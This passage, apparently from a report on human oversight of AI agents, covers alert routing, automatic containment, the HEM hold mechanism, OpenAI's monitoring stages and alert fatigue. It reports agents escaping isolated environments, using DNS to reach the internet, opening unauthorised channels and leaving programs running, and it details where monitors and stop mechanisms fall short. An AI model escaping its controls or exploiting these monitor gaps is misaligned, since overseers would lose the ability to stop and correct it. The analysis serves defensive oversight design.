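Giving an overseer more context may not lead to better decisions. Additional details can reveal a mistake, but they can also make the one fact that matters harder to find and slow the overseer down. AWS asserts that too little context turns review into a formality, but cites no supporting study. Sato gives detailed requirements for the request but reports no trial with real overseers. Chernov compared what two kinds of record contained, but did not measure how well people used them.

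A controlled trial of the layered format would be fairly simple. Researchers would randomly assign overseers to see the summary alone, the record alone or both, then have them judge past cases that include real violations and false alarms. The researchers would count the harmful actions that overseers allowed and the harmless ones they refused, and time each decision. They would also put a serious error that contradicts the record in a few summaries, to measure how often overseers notice it.

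Such a trial needs about 200 independent judgements in each group to have a good chance of telling a 10% error rate from a 20% one. It needs more if a few overseers make all the judgements, because one person's mistakes tend to be similar. A small company may not have enough overseers for this, but it can log whether they open the record before deciding. If they almost never do, the company should treat the summary as the whole alert and test its accuracy accordingly.

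## Who receives the alert and what they can decide

The sample alert for the invoice agent gives the recipient 15 minutes to decide whether to revoke a credential. The accountant who uses the agent knows which suppliers are waiting to be paid but probably can't revoke the credential. A security analyst can revoke it in seconds but may not know that payments are due at 07:00. An organisation therefore has to decide in advance who gets which alerts and what each person is allowed to do in response.

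### The possible overseers

Job titles vary, but most companies that run agents have people in roles like these.

| Overseer | What they know best | What they can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| User who gave the task | What they meant, and how urgent the result is | Clarify the task, stop their own session |
| Agent's owner | What the agent is for, and which work depends on it | Change its tools and permissions, take it out of service |
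| On-call engineer | How the affected systems work | Pause the agent, suspend credentials, undo changes |
| Security operations | Known attacks, and what other accounts are doing | Suspend any account, isolate machines, preserve evidence |
| AI safety team | How the model tends to behave | Withdraw a model version, order tests, adjust the monitors |
| Privacy or legal staff | Which duties apply to leaked data | Decide on notices to outsiders, stop the deletion of records |

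At least one recipient of every urgent alert must be able to stop the agent. A privacy lawyer may need to hear about the 200 leaked records, but if the alert goes only to the lawyer, the agent keeps its access while the lawyer looks for an engineer. In a small company, one person may fill several of these roles. The company then needs a second person who can step in when the first is asleep or gave the agent its task.

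A company that rents its model may also get alerts from the provider. OpenAI has previewed Private Safety Processing, a service that runs automated safety reviews for customers whose content it doesn't retain. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. Someone at the customer has to be ready to receive these alerts, because OpenAI's staff would have too little information to investigate on their own.

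### Routing by cause and severity

The probable cause of a violation determines who can fix it, and the severity determines how quickly they need to know about it. The following table illustrates this with the severity levels from earlier, leaving out violations that the system only records.

| Probable cause | Daily review | Prompt review | Immediate page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | User | User and agent's owner | On-call engineer, then agent's owner |
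| Planted instruction | Security operations | Security operations, and the owners of other agents that read the same source | Security operations and on-call engineer |
| User's misuse | Security operations | Security operations and legal staff | Security operations, then legal staff |
| Agent's overreach | Agent's owner | Agent's owner and AI safety team | On-call engineer and AI safety team |
| Faulty rule | The rule's author | The rule's author and agent's owner | On-call engineer, then the rule's author |
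| Unknown | Agent's owner and security operations | Security operations | On-call engineer and security operations |

Privacy staff should join the response whenever personal data has left the company. In the invoice agent's case, the conversion service's address came from a supplier's invoice, so someone may well have planted an instruction there. The alert should therefore page security operations and the on-call engineer at 02:15. Privacy staff can start on the 200 suppliers in the morning, unless a legal deadline requires them to start sooner.

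The last row matters because the cause is often a guess when the alert goes out. It would be a mistake to delay an urgent alert until someone works out which row it belongs to. The first recipients can pass it on once they know more.

The user appears in only one row of the table. Users are often the best people to ask, because they know what they meant. But if a user is directing the misuse, an alert sent only to them shows them what the monitor noticed and lets them decide whether the misuse continues. They could approve the action, reword the request to avoid the rule, or delete the evidence. Somebody who has stolen the user's login could do the same.

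Even an honest user has a reason to approve the agent's action, since they want the task finished and the harm may fall on somebody else. An accountant with a deadline may well believe that the conversion service is fine. So a second person should see any serious violation. If the evidence points to the user, the second person should see it first and decide when to tell the user. The same applies to the agent's owner or the on-call engineer if either of them gave the agent the task.

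Keeping a suspect off the contact list is awkward in HEM. Sato's system accepts decisions only from people on the alert's contact list, which is a useful protection. But that list comes from a registry attached to the object the agent is trying to change. If the object is a booking and the customer is first on its list, the customer will normally be first for every kind of problem with that booking. A company would need to add its own step to remove a suspect from the list before the alert goes out.

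### When the user is the only overseer

A personal agent may have only its user to ask. In September 2026 OpenAI released dots, agents that run all the time on their own cloud computers and work through a person's connected apps. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, dots have built-in rules for when to act alone and when to ask, and users can add rules that require approval for particular actions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot noticed that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. It prepared the invoice and sent it after the tester approved.

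OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check that runs before a dot acts. The user decides what the dot should ask about, and the check means they don't have to rely on the dot alone to follow those choices. When a dot does research in the background without a request, OpenAI limits it to read-only tools, so it can't send messages or change anything in an app. This is a good way to spare the user a question, because the dot can't take most of the actions worth asking about.

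The user is a sensible overseer for the forgotten invoice because they know whether they wrote the article and would bear most of the consequences if the dot billed the wrong client. User oversight works less well when the user wants something harmful, such as a hundred threatening messages to a former colleague, because the user would approve them. The provider must be able to refuse such requests even if the user approves. OpenAI also offers dots to businesses, where a dot may have access to data that belongs to the employer or its customers. An employee's approval shouldn't be enough to let the dot send that data outside the business.

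Coding agents fall somewhere in between. Claude Code turns to the user after repeated denials, and OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model lets the user resume a paused session after a false alarm. Letting the user decide is reasonable when a developer is working on their own files, but much less so when the agent has been trying to access colleagues' machines.

### Contain, notify, decide

The invoice agent took eight minutes to go from a 200-record sample to the full supplier table. Few people could wake up, read an alert and understand it in that time. The system should therefore contain the agent before notifying the overseer, who then decides what happens next.

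Automatic containment has to be narrow and easy to reverse, because it happens before anyone has checked whether the violation is real. Holding a call or pausing the agent usually qualifies, but wiping the agent's working environment could destroy the work and the evidence.

The sample alert falls short of this standard. It leaves the credential live for 15 minutes while the system waits for an answer, then revokes it. That makes sense only if revoking is hard to reverse. If the company can suspend the credential at 02:14 and restore it before 07:00, suspension disrupts almost nothing and prevents the agent from doing more damage even if everybody sleeps through the alert. The overseer then decides whether to restore access.

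*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI built to stop its own research jobs. Control Room gives every job an ID. Each time a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitor sends its ID to Control Room, which then denies all the job's later requests. The model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the software briefly stores Control Room's recent answers to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

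OpenAI put the stop mechanism where the model runs because researchers' code is scattered and changes often. A job can't avoid the check there by using unusual code. If Control Room fails, all requests are denied, so a fault in one service could halt research across the company. OpenAI evidently prefers that to leaving agents running with no way to stop them.

But cutting off a model's output doesn't stop everything the agent has started. Small programs like those agents left behind in the Hugging Face case would keep running, and an agent can complete a harmful call within 35 seconds. Control Room therefore complements a policy engine that holds dangerous calls, and somebody still has to look for background programs and live credentials.

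OpenAI's published rules differ on how much should happen before a person looks at the concern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, under a rule from August, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Even when both targets are met, the agent can run for up to an hour after the monitors first notice something.

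The guidelines OpenAI proposed on September 29 are stricter. Under them, a priority alert should notify an on-call person and automatically pause the training run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

The August rule at least correctly requires a pause when there is uncertainty. An hour might be enough when agents need a day to get into another company's systems, but it would be far too long for the invoice agent, which could send the whole supplier table through the uncovered tool in one call. The automatic pause seems better wherever pausing would cause little disruption.

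It should also be easier to stop an agent than to restart it. Many people can safely be allowed to pause an agent, because a mistaken pause usually causes only a delay. Before a restart, someone needs to know that the cause is gone. In October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in AI training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, these include shutting down the undesired behaviour and confirming containment before agents resume work. For the invoice agent, this means closing the support-ticket tool and isolating the supplier's invoice before anyone restores the credential.

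### Stopping an agent midway

Pausing an agent can be expensive. Suppose an agent is moving 40,000 customer accounts to a new system and has finished 25,000 when a monitor suspects that it is writing passwords to an open log. An investigation would take 30 minutes, long enough for the agent to move the other 15,000. If there is a 20% chance that the monitor is right, letting the agent continue would expose an expected 3,000 more passwords. If a 30-minute pause costs 1,500 euros, it is worthwhile when each exposed password costs more than 50 cents, a threshold low enough that the agent should be paused.

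Suppose an agent is replacing a firewall's rules and has deleted the old ones but not yet added the new ones. Stopping it then would leave the network open. It would be safer to let the agent finish the next step under supervision, or to have other software restore the old rules.

The difference depends on the state of whatever the agent is changing, so the people who run that system should work out the safe stopping points in advance. Sato similarly requires the organisation to define, for every state in which a session could end, what happens to the object the agent was working on. For example, a half-finished payment batch might go back to draft, while a confirmed booking stays as it is.

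An organisation shouldn't rely on the agent's opinion about whether it is safe to stop. An agent that is trying to finish a forbidden task could always claim that stopping would be harmful, and sometimes it would be right. If nobody has defined a safe stopping point, one compromise is to remove only the access that makes the violation dangerous. For example, the agent moving customer accounts could continue once the system has closed the log to outside readers.

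### How HEM holds a session

HEM defines the whole sequence from hold to decision. A session starts as inactive and becomes pending when something triggers an escalation. A valid decision makes it resolved, and it then returns to inactive. If a person runs out of time, the session enters a timeout state. If everyone on the list runs out of time, the session becomes "chain exhausted".

While the session is pending, the controlling component rejects every change the agent tries to make to the object, even changes the policies allow. The agent may still read the object's state and the event log, and make plans. The hold covers only changes that go through the controlling component, so it might not stop the invoice agent from using the support-ticket tool.

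The system contacts people in a fixed order. Suppose the invoice agent's list is the on-call engineer, the agent's owner and the head of security, each with five minutes to respond. At 02:15 the message to the engineer fails because the phone number is out of date, so the system alerts the owner immediately. The message arrives, but the owner is asleep. At 02:20 the owner's time runs out, and the head of security must get the alert within 30 seconds. If nobody has answered by about 02:25, the system applies the outcome the company chose beforehand.

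A person who needs longer can defer once, by no more than their original time. If all three people received the message and deferred for the full five minutes, the wait would be 31 minutes including the handovers, and the 02:30 deadline in the sample alert would pass. To meet that deadline, the company would have to give each person about two minutes, which is very little for someone who has just woken up. It would be easier to suspend the credential first and let people take their time.

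When someone doesn't respond to an alert in time, the system can contact the next person, suspend the object, end the session or approve the action automatically. Sato forbids automatic approval for high-value changes and for any hold that a policy caused. Where automatic approval is allowed, the policies must still permit the action. If the last person doesn't respond in time, the system can only suspend the object or end the session, and suspension is the default.

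Suspending a session leaves it pending until somebody resolves it by hand, and the agent keeps its authority. Ending the session withdraws that authority, so the company should choose this option for the invoice agent, with its uncovered tool. If the owner wakes up at 02:40 and tries to approve the upload, the system rejects the decision and records the attempt.

The hold also lets attackers keep an object frozen by repeatedly triggering escalations, so Sato requires limits on how often an agent can trigger them.

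### The six decisions

A person who answers in time has six options.

| Decision | Effect | Possible use for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The action goes to a policy check and runs if the policies permit it | Allow the upload, if the service is now on the approved list |
| Approve with constraints | The same, with extra conditions added to the check, which can expire | Allow it for ten minutes, without the bank details, if a policy can apply that condition |
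| Redirect | The original action doesn't run, and a different one does if the policies permit it | Convert the file with an internal tool |
| Terminate | The session ends and the agent's authority for it is revoked | Stop the agent and investigate |
| Defer | The hold continues for longer | Take two minutes to check whether the agent can edit bank details |
| Approve with payment | The agent gets a larger budget | None, because this applies only to a shortage of resources |

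An overseer may want to reject the upload but let the agent continue with the other invoices. Sato has a "deny" option, but only for requests to clarify or confirm an action in advance, and the draft notes that the option's status is unsettled. In other cases, the overseer can't simply refuse the action and has to redirect the agent to something harmless or end the session.

The system also rejects a decision to terminate unless it comes with a written reason that includes the safety basis. Approval needs a written reason only in certain high-risk fields, such as medicine and aviation, so a tired overseer can approve an ordinary action with less effort than it takes to stop the agent. It would be better to let the overseer end the session at once and write the explanation afterwards.

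### An approval that a policy overrules

In HEM, an action that a policy denies doesn't run, even if the human overseer approves it. Sato separates whether an action is appropriate in context, which the overseer decides, from whether it is permitted, which the policies determine.

Suppose an intruder is copying data from a company's live database at 3 a.m. A maintenance agent asks for human approval to close the database's outside connections, and the on-call engineer approves within a minute. But a policy forbids agents to change network settings on live systems, so the system refuses the change and the intruder keeps copying data.

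The engineer can close the connections by hand, if they have access and know how. They could also redirect the agent to a permitted action, such as suspending the account that the intruder is using, but only in a new escalation, because the approval closed the first one. If they had first chosen to redirect the agent and the policies had denied that, they could have submitted another decision in the same escalation. Starting again takes time, and the only obstacle is a rule whose author probably didn't anticipate this situation.

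The argument for the rule is that the engineer might be wrong. Suppose there is no intruder, and somebody has planted false evidence of one so that the company will cut off its own customers. The same approval would cause an outage that the policy would prevent. The rule also limits what a thief could do with a key stolen from an overseer. These benefits are large on an ordinary night, when most requests to break a policy are bad ideas.

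The best solution is to write the emergency into the policy beforehand. HEM allows this because approval with constraints adds facts to the policy check. The ban on network changes could have an exception only for closing connections, which applies when two named people have declared an emergency in the past ten minutes. In Cedar, the rule language HEM uses, a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it, so the exception has to be part of the ban. The company must also control who can add which facts, because a "constraint" of this kind makes more actions possible, despite its name, and a careless policy could let one overseer unlock almost anything.

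The hold may cause more trouble in an emergency than the denial. In the earlier example of a gas terminal, an agent can stop a transfer on its own when a sensor shows a leak. If HEM has already put that transfer on hold for an unrelated reason, it rejects every change the agent proposes, including the stop. The draft calls this prohibition absolute. A company that uses HEM for physical equipment would need a separate safety system that can shut the equipment down without the agent.

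### How OpenAI routes its own alerts

OpenAI has published the most detail about internal routing. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, the company monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. It relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's behaviour. Once employees use a model for practical work, it may have access to the internet, Slack and internal code. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the same post, says that OpenAI monitors models in real time at this stage, especially for attempts to get around security limits or send sensitive data to unauthorised places.

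That is a big change from the monitor that IT Brief UK described in March 2026, which reviewed coding sessions after they had ended.

Several automated stages now run before a person is involved. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* summarises OpenAI's October 29 description of these stages. Small classifiers first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity, and OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of what they clear. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the events and can run code in isolation to test the evidence. Reinforcement learning runs for frontier models and OpenAI's internal coding traffic go straight to the reviewing model because of how sensitive the classifiers are.

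For sensitive work, another automated step compares the agent's transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. The top-priority alerts go to the security and training teams, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the same description. This pairing is sensible because the security team understands break-ins and the training team can judge how a pause will affect the training run. The filtering leaves these teams fewer alerts to review, but a real violation that the automated stages dismiss may never reach anybody.

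When OpenAI replayed the July incident through its new monitors, it found that they would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that this is the company's own reconstruction, with no published independent validation. The monitors should also be expected to do well on the incident that prompted the changes. In July, OpenAI had a more basic problem than routing alerts, because it hadn't switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in the evaluations where the incident began.

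In September, a model in training used DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on October 1. The person who opens an alert can't normally make a decision that consequential. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review judgements about whether a model's protections are sufficient, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board.

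Three minutes is a fast response, but this is one case that OpenAI chose to publish. It doesn't show how long people usually take or how many escapes the monitors missed.

### Misalignment or security incident

How a company classifies an incident can determine who hears about it. A German-language comment on Global Security Mag, apparently about OpenAI, claims that agents found a way outside their intended scope and used it to set up a lasting, unauthorised communication channel. According to the comment, the company first classed the incident as model misalignment rather than a security incident, so it became known only when researchers published their findings.

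This claim is unconfirmed. The comment doesn't name the incident or cite an account from the company. It reads like a security vendor's argument for its own approach, and it quotes a survey by Keeper Security, which sells access-management software. The channel resembles the message board in the Hugging Face case, but OpenAI disclosed that incident itself in July. The comment may be about an earlier episode, or wrong about how the incident became public.

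If the claim is true, the label delayed publicity, though there is no evidence that it also delayed containment. A label could easily delay containment in a company that sends security and alignment incidents to different teams. OpenAI's October description includes a separate investigator for each. The security investigator looks for cases that may need intervention, such as a sandbox escape, while the alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying. An agent that escapes because it is misaligned fits both descriptions. If only the alignment team receives the case, its members may treat it as an interesting finding while the agent's stolen credentials still work.

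A company can avoid this by routing alerts according to what the agent did and working out why later. If an agent crosses a security boundary, the security team's deadline should apply whether the cause was an attacker, a mistake or the model's own goal. The practices from the three US agencies take this approach. They apply when agents act without instruction in ways that undermine an operator's rules or safeguards, which would cover the incident in the comment under either label. The alignment team should get the alert at the same time, because fixing the sandbox won't explain why the agent looked for a hole in it.

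## Alert fatigue

Sending an alert to both the security team and the alignment team makes it more likely that the right person sees it, but it also gives both teams more to read. People who get too many alerts, most of them unimportant, start to pay less attention and judge each one less carefully, which is usually called alert fatigue. An overseer who has just spent three seconds dismissing each of forty false alarms may spend the same three seconds on the invoice agent's alert.

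Approval requests can also cause fatigue. Anthropic built an automatic reviewer for Claude Code partly because users who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users avoid the clicking by turning off every prompt, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. Fatigue can therefore end human oversight without anyone in the organisation deciding to drop it.

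### Four causes

The simplest cause of alert fatigue is volume. An overseer who needs five minutes per alert can handle only 48 in four hours, even if all of them are real and serious.

Low precision can cause fatigue with far fewer alerts. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real violations. After 99 false alarms, an overseer has good reason to expect the hundredth alert to be false too, and will probably read it with that expectation.

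Repeated alerts are a problem even when they are correct. If an agent asks for the same forbidden file every ten minutes, the overseer learns nothing new from the fifth alert and may not notice that the sixth is about a different file.

Finally, some alerts are accurate and new but need no decision, such as "The engine blocked a call, and the agent found a permitted route". The overseer can only close them, and someone who closes many alerts without thinking is more likely to do the same with one that matters.

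Each cause of alert fatigue needs a different fix. Adding a second overseer halves the number of alerts the first must review, but doesn't reduce the share that are false. A better detector reduces that share, but still sends accurate alerts that need no decision. A severity threshold should keep those out of the queue.

### Why most alerts are false

Real violations are rare, so even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, 10 of which contain a real violation, and its monitor detects 95% of these. The monitor also flags some of the 99,990 harmless sessions. If $b$ is the share of sessions with a real violation (the base rate), $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, then

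$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}.$$

The table gives the results for three false-alarm rates, assuming five minutes of review per alert.

| False-alarm rate | Real violations flagged per day | False alarms per day | Precision | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% | 9 hours |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% | 1.6 hours |

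Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the company would need 21 people to review alerts for four hours a day each. Better detection would barely help, because catching all 10 violations would raise precision at that rate only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

Accuracy, the share of all sessions that a monitor classifies correctly, is misleading here because a monitor that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate. In a post on its monitoring system, Snowflake mentions 98.2% accuracy with fast decision models but doesn't describe the test data. A monitor with that accuracy would make 1,800 mistakes a day in this example.

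A company can raise the base rate of violations by monitoring only the sessions where they are more likely. If 20,000 of the 100,000 sessions have access to sensitive data and contain all 10 violations, monitoring only those raises precision to about 4.5% at a 1% false positive rate. But the company will miss any violations that occur in the sessions it doesn't monitor.

The base rate can also fall. If better agents cut the number of violations from 10 a day to 1, the precision of the monitor with a 0.01% false-alarm rate drops from 49% to 9%. The company is safer, but its overseers get ten false alarms for every real alert and have more reason to stop reading them.

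### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake has published a rare count of what reviewers found when they checked a monitor's flags. The reviewers examined 610 sessions from agents used by Snowflake's own staff, looking at the original requests, what the agents did, whether the work was authorised and the outcome.

| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
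| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all 28 unsettled cases were real, precision would be only 8%. Most of the flagged work involved the same steps as an attack, such as checking permissions, troubleshooting or reviewing the company's defences. Snowflake found that neither these steps nor the model's confidence could replace knowledge of the context, which weakens the case for sorting the queue by confidence score.

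Snowflake warns against treating these results as a measure of accuracy in production. The reviewers looked only at sessions the detector had flagged, so the count doesn't measure how many violations it missed. The reviewers also used a conservative standard, 26 cases remained unresolved, and Snowflake was reporting on its own data.

A second version of Snowflake's post, which seems to be later, doesn't mention the 610 sessions. It reports the trial on ordinary engineering work, in which one of three flags proved real. Three flags are too few to show that the system improved, even though one in three looks much better than 21 in 610.

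That version adds that Snowflake now processes about 18,000 records of agents' work a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. A small team could review that many. But if only 1 in 10,000 sessions contained a real violation and a monitor flagged 0.2% of sessions, at most 5% of its flags would be correct.

### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

More alerts can make an organisation less safe even if a person looks at every one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, illustrates this with a simulation. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might attempt, most of them hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. Actions that reached a chosen threshold went to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability at the $\ell$-th escalation was

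$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr).$$

Here $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. When $C$ is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 escalations, but the share of dangerous actions they catch falls to 60% by the 45th and to 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the threshold to find what share of actions to escalate so that the fewest dangerous ones got through.

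| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the reviewer has a capacity of 25, escalating all 125 actions means the reviewer handles about half of them at the lowest level of reliability. Escalating 64% lets some dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer is more reliable on the actions that are escalated.

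This result follows from the fatigue that Turan assumed, as the paper acknowledges, so it isn't evidence about real people. It also depends on the software choosing well, because leaving actions out helps only if most of them are safe. If the software left actions out at random, escalating more would always catch more of the dangerous actions on average, since even the exhausted reviewer catches one in five of them.

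The percentages don't transfer to a real company either. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation were dangerous, compared with 1 session in 10,000 in the example above. The simulated reviewer never recovers, so the simulation can't show whether 25 alerts is a reasonable load for an hour or a week. It is more useful as a reason for a company to measure its own overseers' capacity.

Turan also tested whether reviewers would agree about what is risky, using language models to play a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one focused on strict compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers may differ more or less than this, but if they differ at all, a monitor's precision depends partly on who checks its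 alerts and may change when a company changes reviewers, even if the monitor stays the same.

### How people respond to repeated prompts

Security teams and hospitals had to deal with alert fatigue long before AI agents. Turan treats it as well established in security operations, citing a 2025 survey by Tariq and colleagues. For medicine, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites work by Ancker and colleagues (2017) on workload, complexity and repeated alerts in software that advises clinicians. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that companies track something similar for agents, such as whether an overseer disagrees with the agent less often as the day goes on.

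The most direct figures on agents come from coding tools. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An attentive user would do the same if 97% of the proposed actions were fine, so this rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading. A test of their attention has to include actions they should refuse.

Anthropic reports that its automatic reviewer did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. According to Hyrax, a website that covered the change, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the automatic reviewer caught 937, or 89%. The testers blocked roughly 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat.

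If these figures are right, fatigue explains only a small part of the problem. The testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands when they were fresh, so even perfectly timed breaks would have left most of them undetected. Turan's simulated reviewer starts out making no mistakes, which is far too optimistic. The testers may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed that a prompt about a routine task was routine.

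These numbers are uncertain, partly because Anthropic was testing its own product and Hyrax's account is second-hand. Testers with nothing of their own at stake may also be less careful than developers working on their own files. The fall from 17% to 5% could partly reflect differences between the people or commands in short and long sessions.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts by reflex. That is plausible, though developers may reject a plan because they prefer another design. Either way, it seems better to ask people a few substantial questions than many small ones.

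Overseers who get alerts about violations should do better than 13.6%, because they know software has found a problem and because they may have no stake in the task. How much better is unknown, and the advantage will shrink if nearly every alert turns out to be false.

A policy engine can hold an agent's call until somebody answers, so a slow, careful review does less harm than it would with a hospital alarm. But agents can produce alerts much faster than people can read them. South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents spread, and warns that they will approve them by reflex. Approving broad permissions in advance would reduce the number of requests, but would give agents more access than they need for most tasks.

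### Sending fewer alerts

Grouping related events is usually the easiest way to reduce alert fatigue. If 1,000 false alarms come from 50 causes, an overseer can deal with 50 groups instead of 1,000 separate alerts. Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar for ordinary approvals, with the agent finishing a logical unit of work before the user reviews all the changes together.

Grouping alerts can hide the most important event. Suppose an agent makes 30 attempts to upload a log file and one attempt to upload the supplier table. An alert that reads "31 uploads blocked" makes these look like the same mistake. A group should have the severity of its worst event, and a new destination or type of data should start a new group.

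Grouping can also delay alerts. The invoice agent took eight minutes to go from the sample to the full table. A system that collected related events for ten minutes before alerting the overseer would have been too late to prevent the second attempt. A better system sends the first alert at once and adds later events to it.

Correcting noisy rules prevents false alarms, but somebody has to record why each alert was false, find the rules responsible and change them. Snowflake's reviewers must give a rationale for every finding, which provides this record but takes time. The company next plans to give the system evidence about ownership, authorisation and the requested scope before it escalates. This should help with the 561 authorised sessions, since their mechanics looked risky and only the context showed that they were fine.

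Every exception to a rule can let a real violation through. If the company exempts its security testers, somebody who steals a tester's login gets the exemption too. Before changing a rule, the company should run the new version on past violations to check that it still catches them. With only 21 confirmed cases, this is a weak test, because a rule that catches all 21 could easily be missing one violation in ten.

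An alert budget sets how many alerts an overseer should get in a day. Industrial plants have long used similar limits for operators' alarms. A budget makes the company notice when its monitors produce more work than its people can do, but it doesn't reduce the number of violations. In the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor flagged nine or ten real violations a day, but an overseer who reviewed 48 randomly chosen alerts a day would see only about one every two days.

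Sorting the alerts by likely harm would improve on that if the company has good information about harm. A company that exceeds its alert budget should fix a rule, slow the agents down or hire someone rather than discard the extra alerts. All three options cost money, so managers will be tempted to rely on the limit instead.

### Rotation and forced rest

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, moving people between tasks, and sharing long or high-stakes oversight among several people. These measures are sensible for any work that requires sustained attention, but they mean more people need training and access, and each handover can lose information. If an agent makes one suspicious attempt before a shift change and another after it, both overseers may miss the pattern unless the second alert refers to the first.

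Rotation also can't make up for very low precision. A fresh overseer with 1,000 false alarms a day soon becomes a tired one.

HEM, the draft mechanism that holds an agent until a person decides, can force an overseer to rest. Sato defines a "human readiness score" between 0 and 1. By default, the speed of the overseer's decisions counts for 25% of the score, their variety, the written reasons for them and the length of the session count for 20% each, and signs of emotional strain count for 15%. If the score falls below 0.40 and there is another sign of fatigue, such as three approvals in a row in under 10 seconds each, the system stops accepting that person's approvals. This break lasts 30 minutes by default and at least 10 minutes.

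In Sato's example, a purchasing agent sends 47 confirmation requests in 90 minutes. After 40 approvals, the approver's time per decision has fallen from 45 seconds to under 3 seconds. The system enforces the remaining decisions.

The score works well for someone who approves ten requests in a row in under three seconds each and never writes a reason. That person scores at most 0.35, even at the start of a session. But an expert who gets ten easy requests may behave the same way and score just as low. A tired person who spends 45 seconds on each request without paying attention, and writes "looks fine" each time, scores at least 0.45, so the rest period never begins. The score measures how people click, which is only loosely related to whether they understand what they approve.

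Sato requires a second person on the contact list who can receive requests during the rest period, so a company with a single overseer can't use the rule and still comply with the draft. The rest doesn't apply to the second person unless the company chooses that setting. At the rate in Sato's example, a 30-minute rest sends about 16 requests to the second person. That is manageable in an office during the day, but at 2 a.m. it means waking a colleague who may be in no better condition than the person resting.

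The rule blocks only approvals, so the resting overseer can still stop an agent. Requests that nobody approves stay on hold or time out. Before accepting new approvals, the system must again show the first overseer any requests still on hold. A company should decide in advance which kinds of work can wait for half an hour.

Because somebody could create a flood of requests on purpose, Sato makes an exception when one agent sent a large share of recent requests. The system then raises an alert about a suspected attack and doesn't make the overseer take a break. This keeps the overseer available but leaves a tired person approving requests. A single noisy agent is a common cause of fatigue even when there is no attack, and the exception might even apply to Sato's purchasing agent, depending on how a company counts requests. Sending the noisy agent's requests to the second person while the first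 rests would be safer.

### Planted tests

A company can measure its overseers' attention directly by planting false alerts with a known correct answer. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining for the overseer. Unlike a readiness score, canaries test whether the overseer spots the problem. They would identify someone who waits 45 seconds and then approves everything, without flagging an expert who answers quickly and correctly.

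Measuring one person reliably takes many tests. If an overseer misses 4 of 20, their true miss rate could be from about 6% to 44%. Pooling the results for a team gives a better estimate of the team's performance but won't identify the person who needs a break.

Test alerts also add to the volume they are meant to help overseers handle. One a day adds little to 20 alerts, but ten a day would add a lot, and overseers might start to assume that any dramatic alert is a test. The tests have to look like real cases, including the boring ones, and overseers' responses to them must not trigger real containment. If a test led an overseer to revoke the payment agent's credential, payments to suppliers would be held up.

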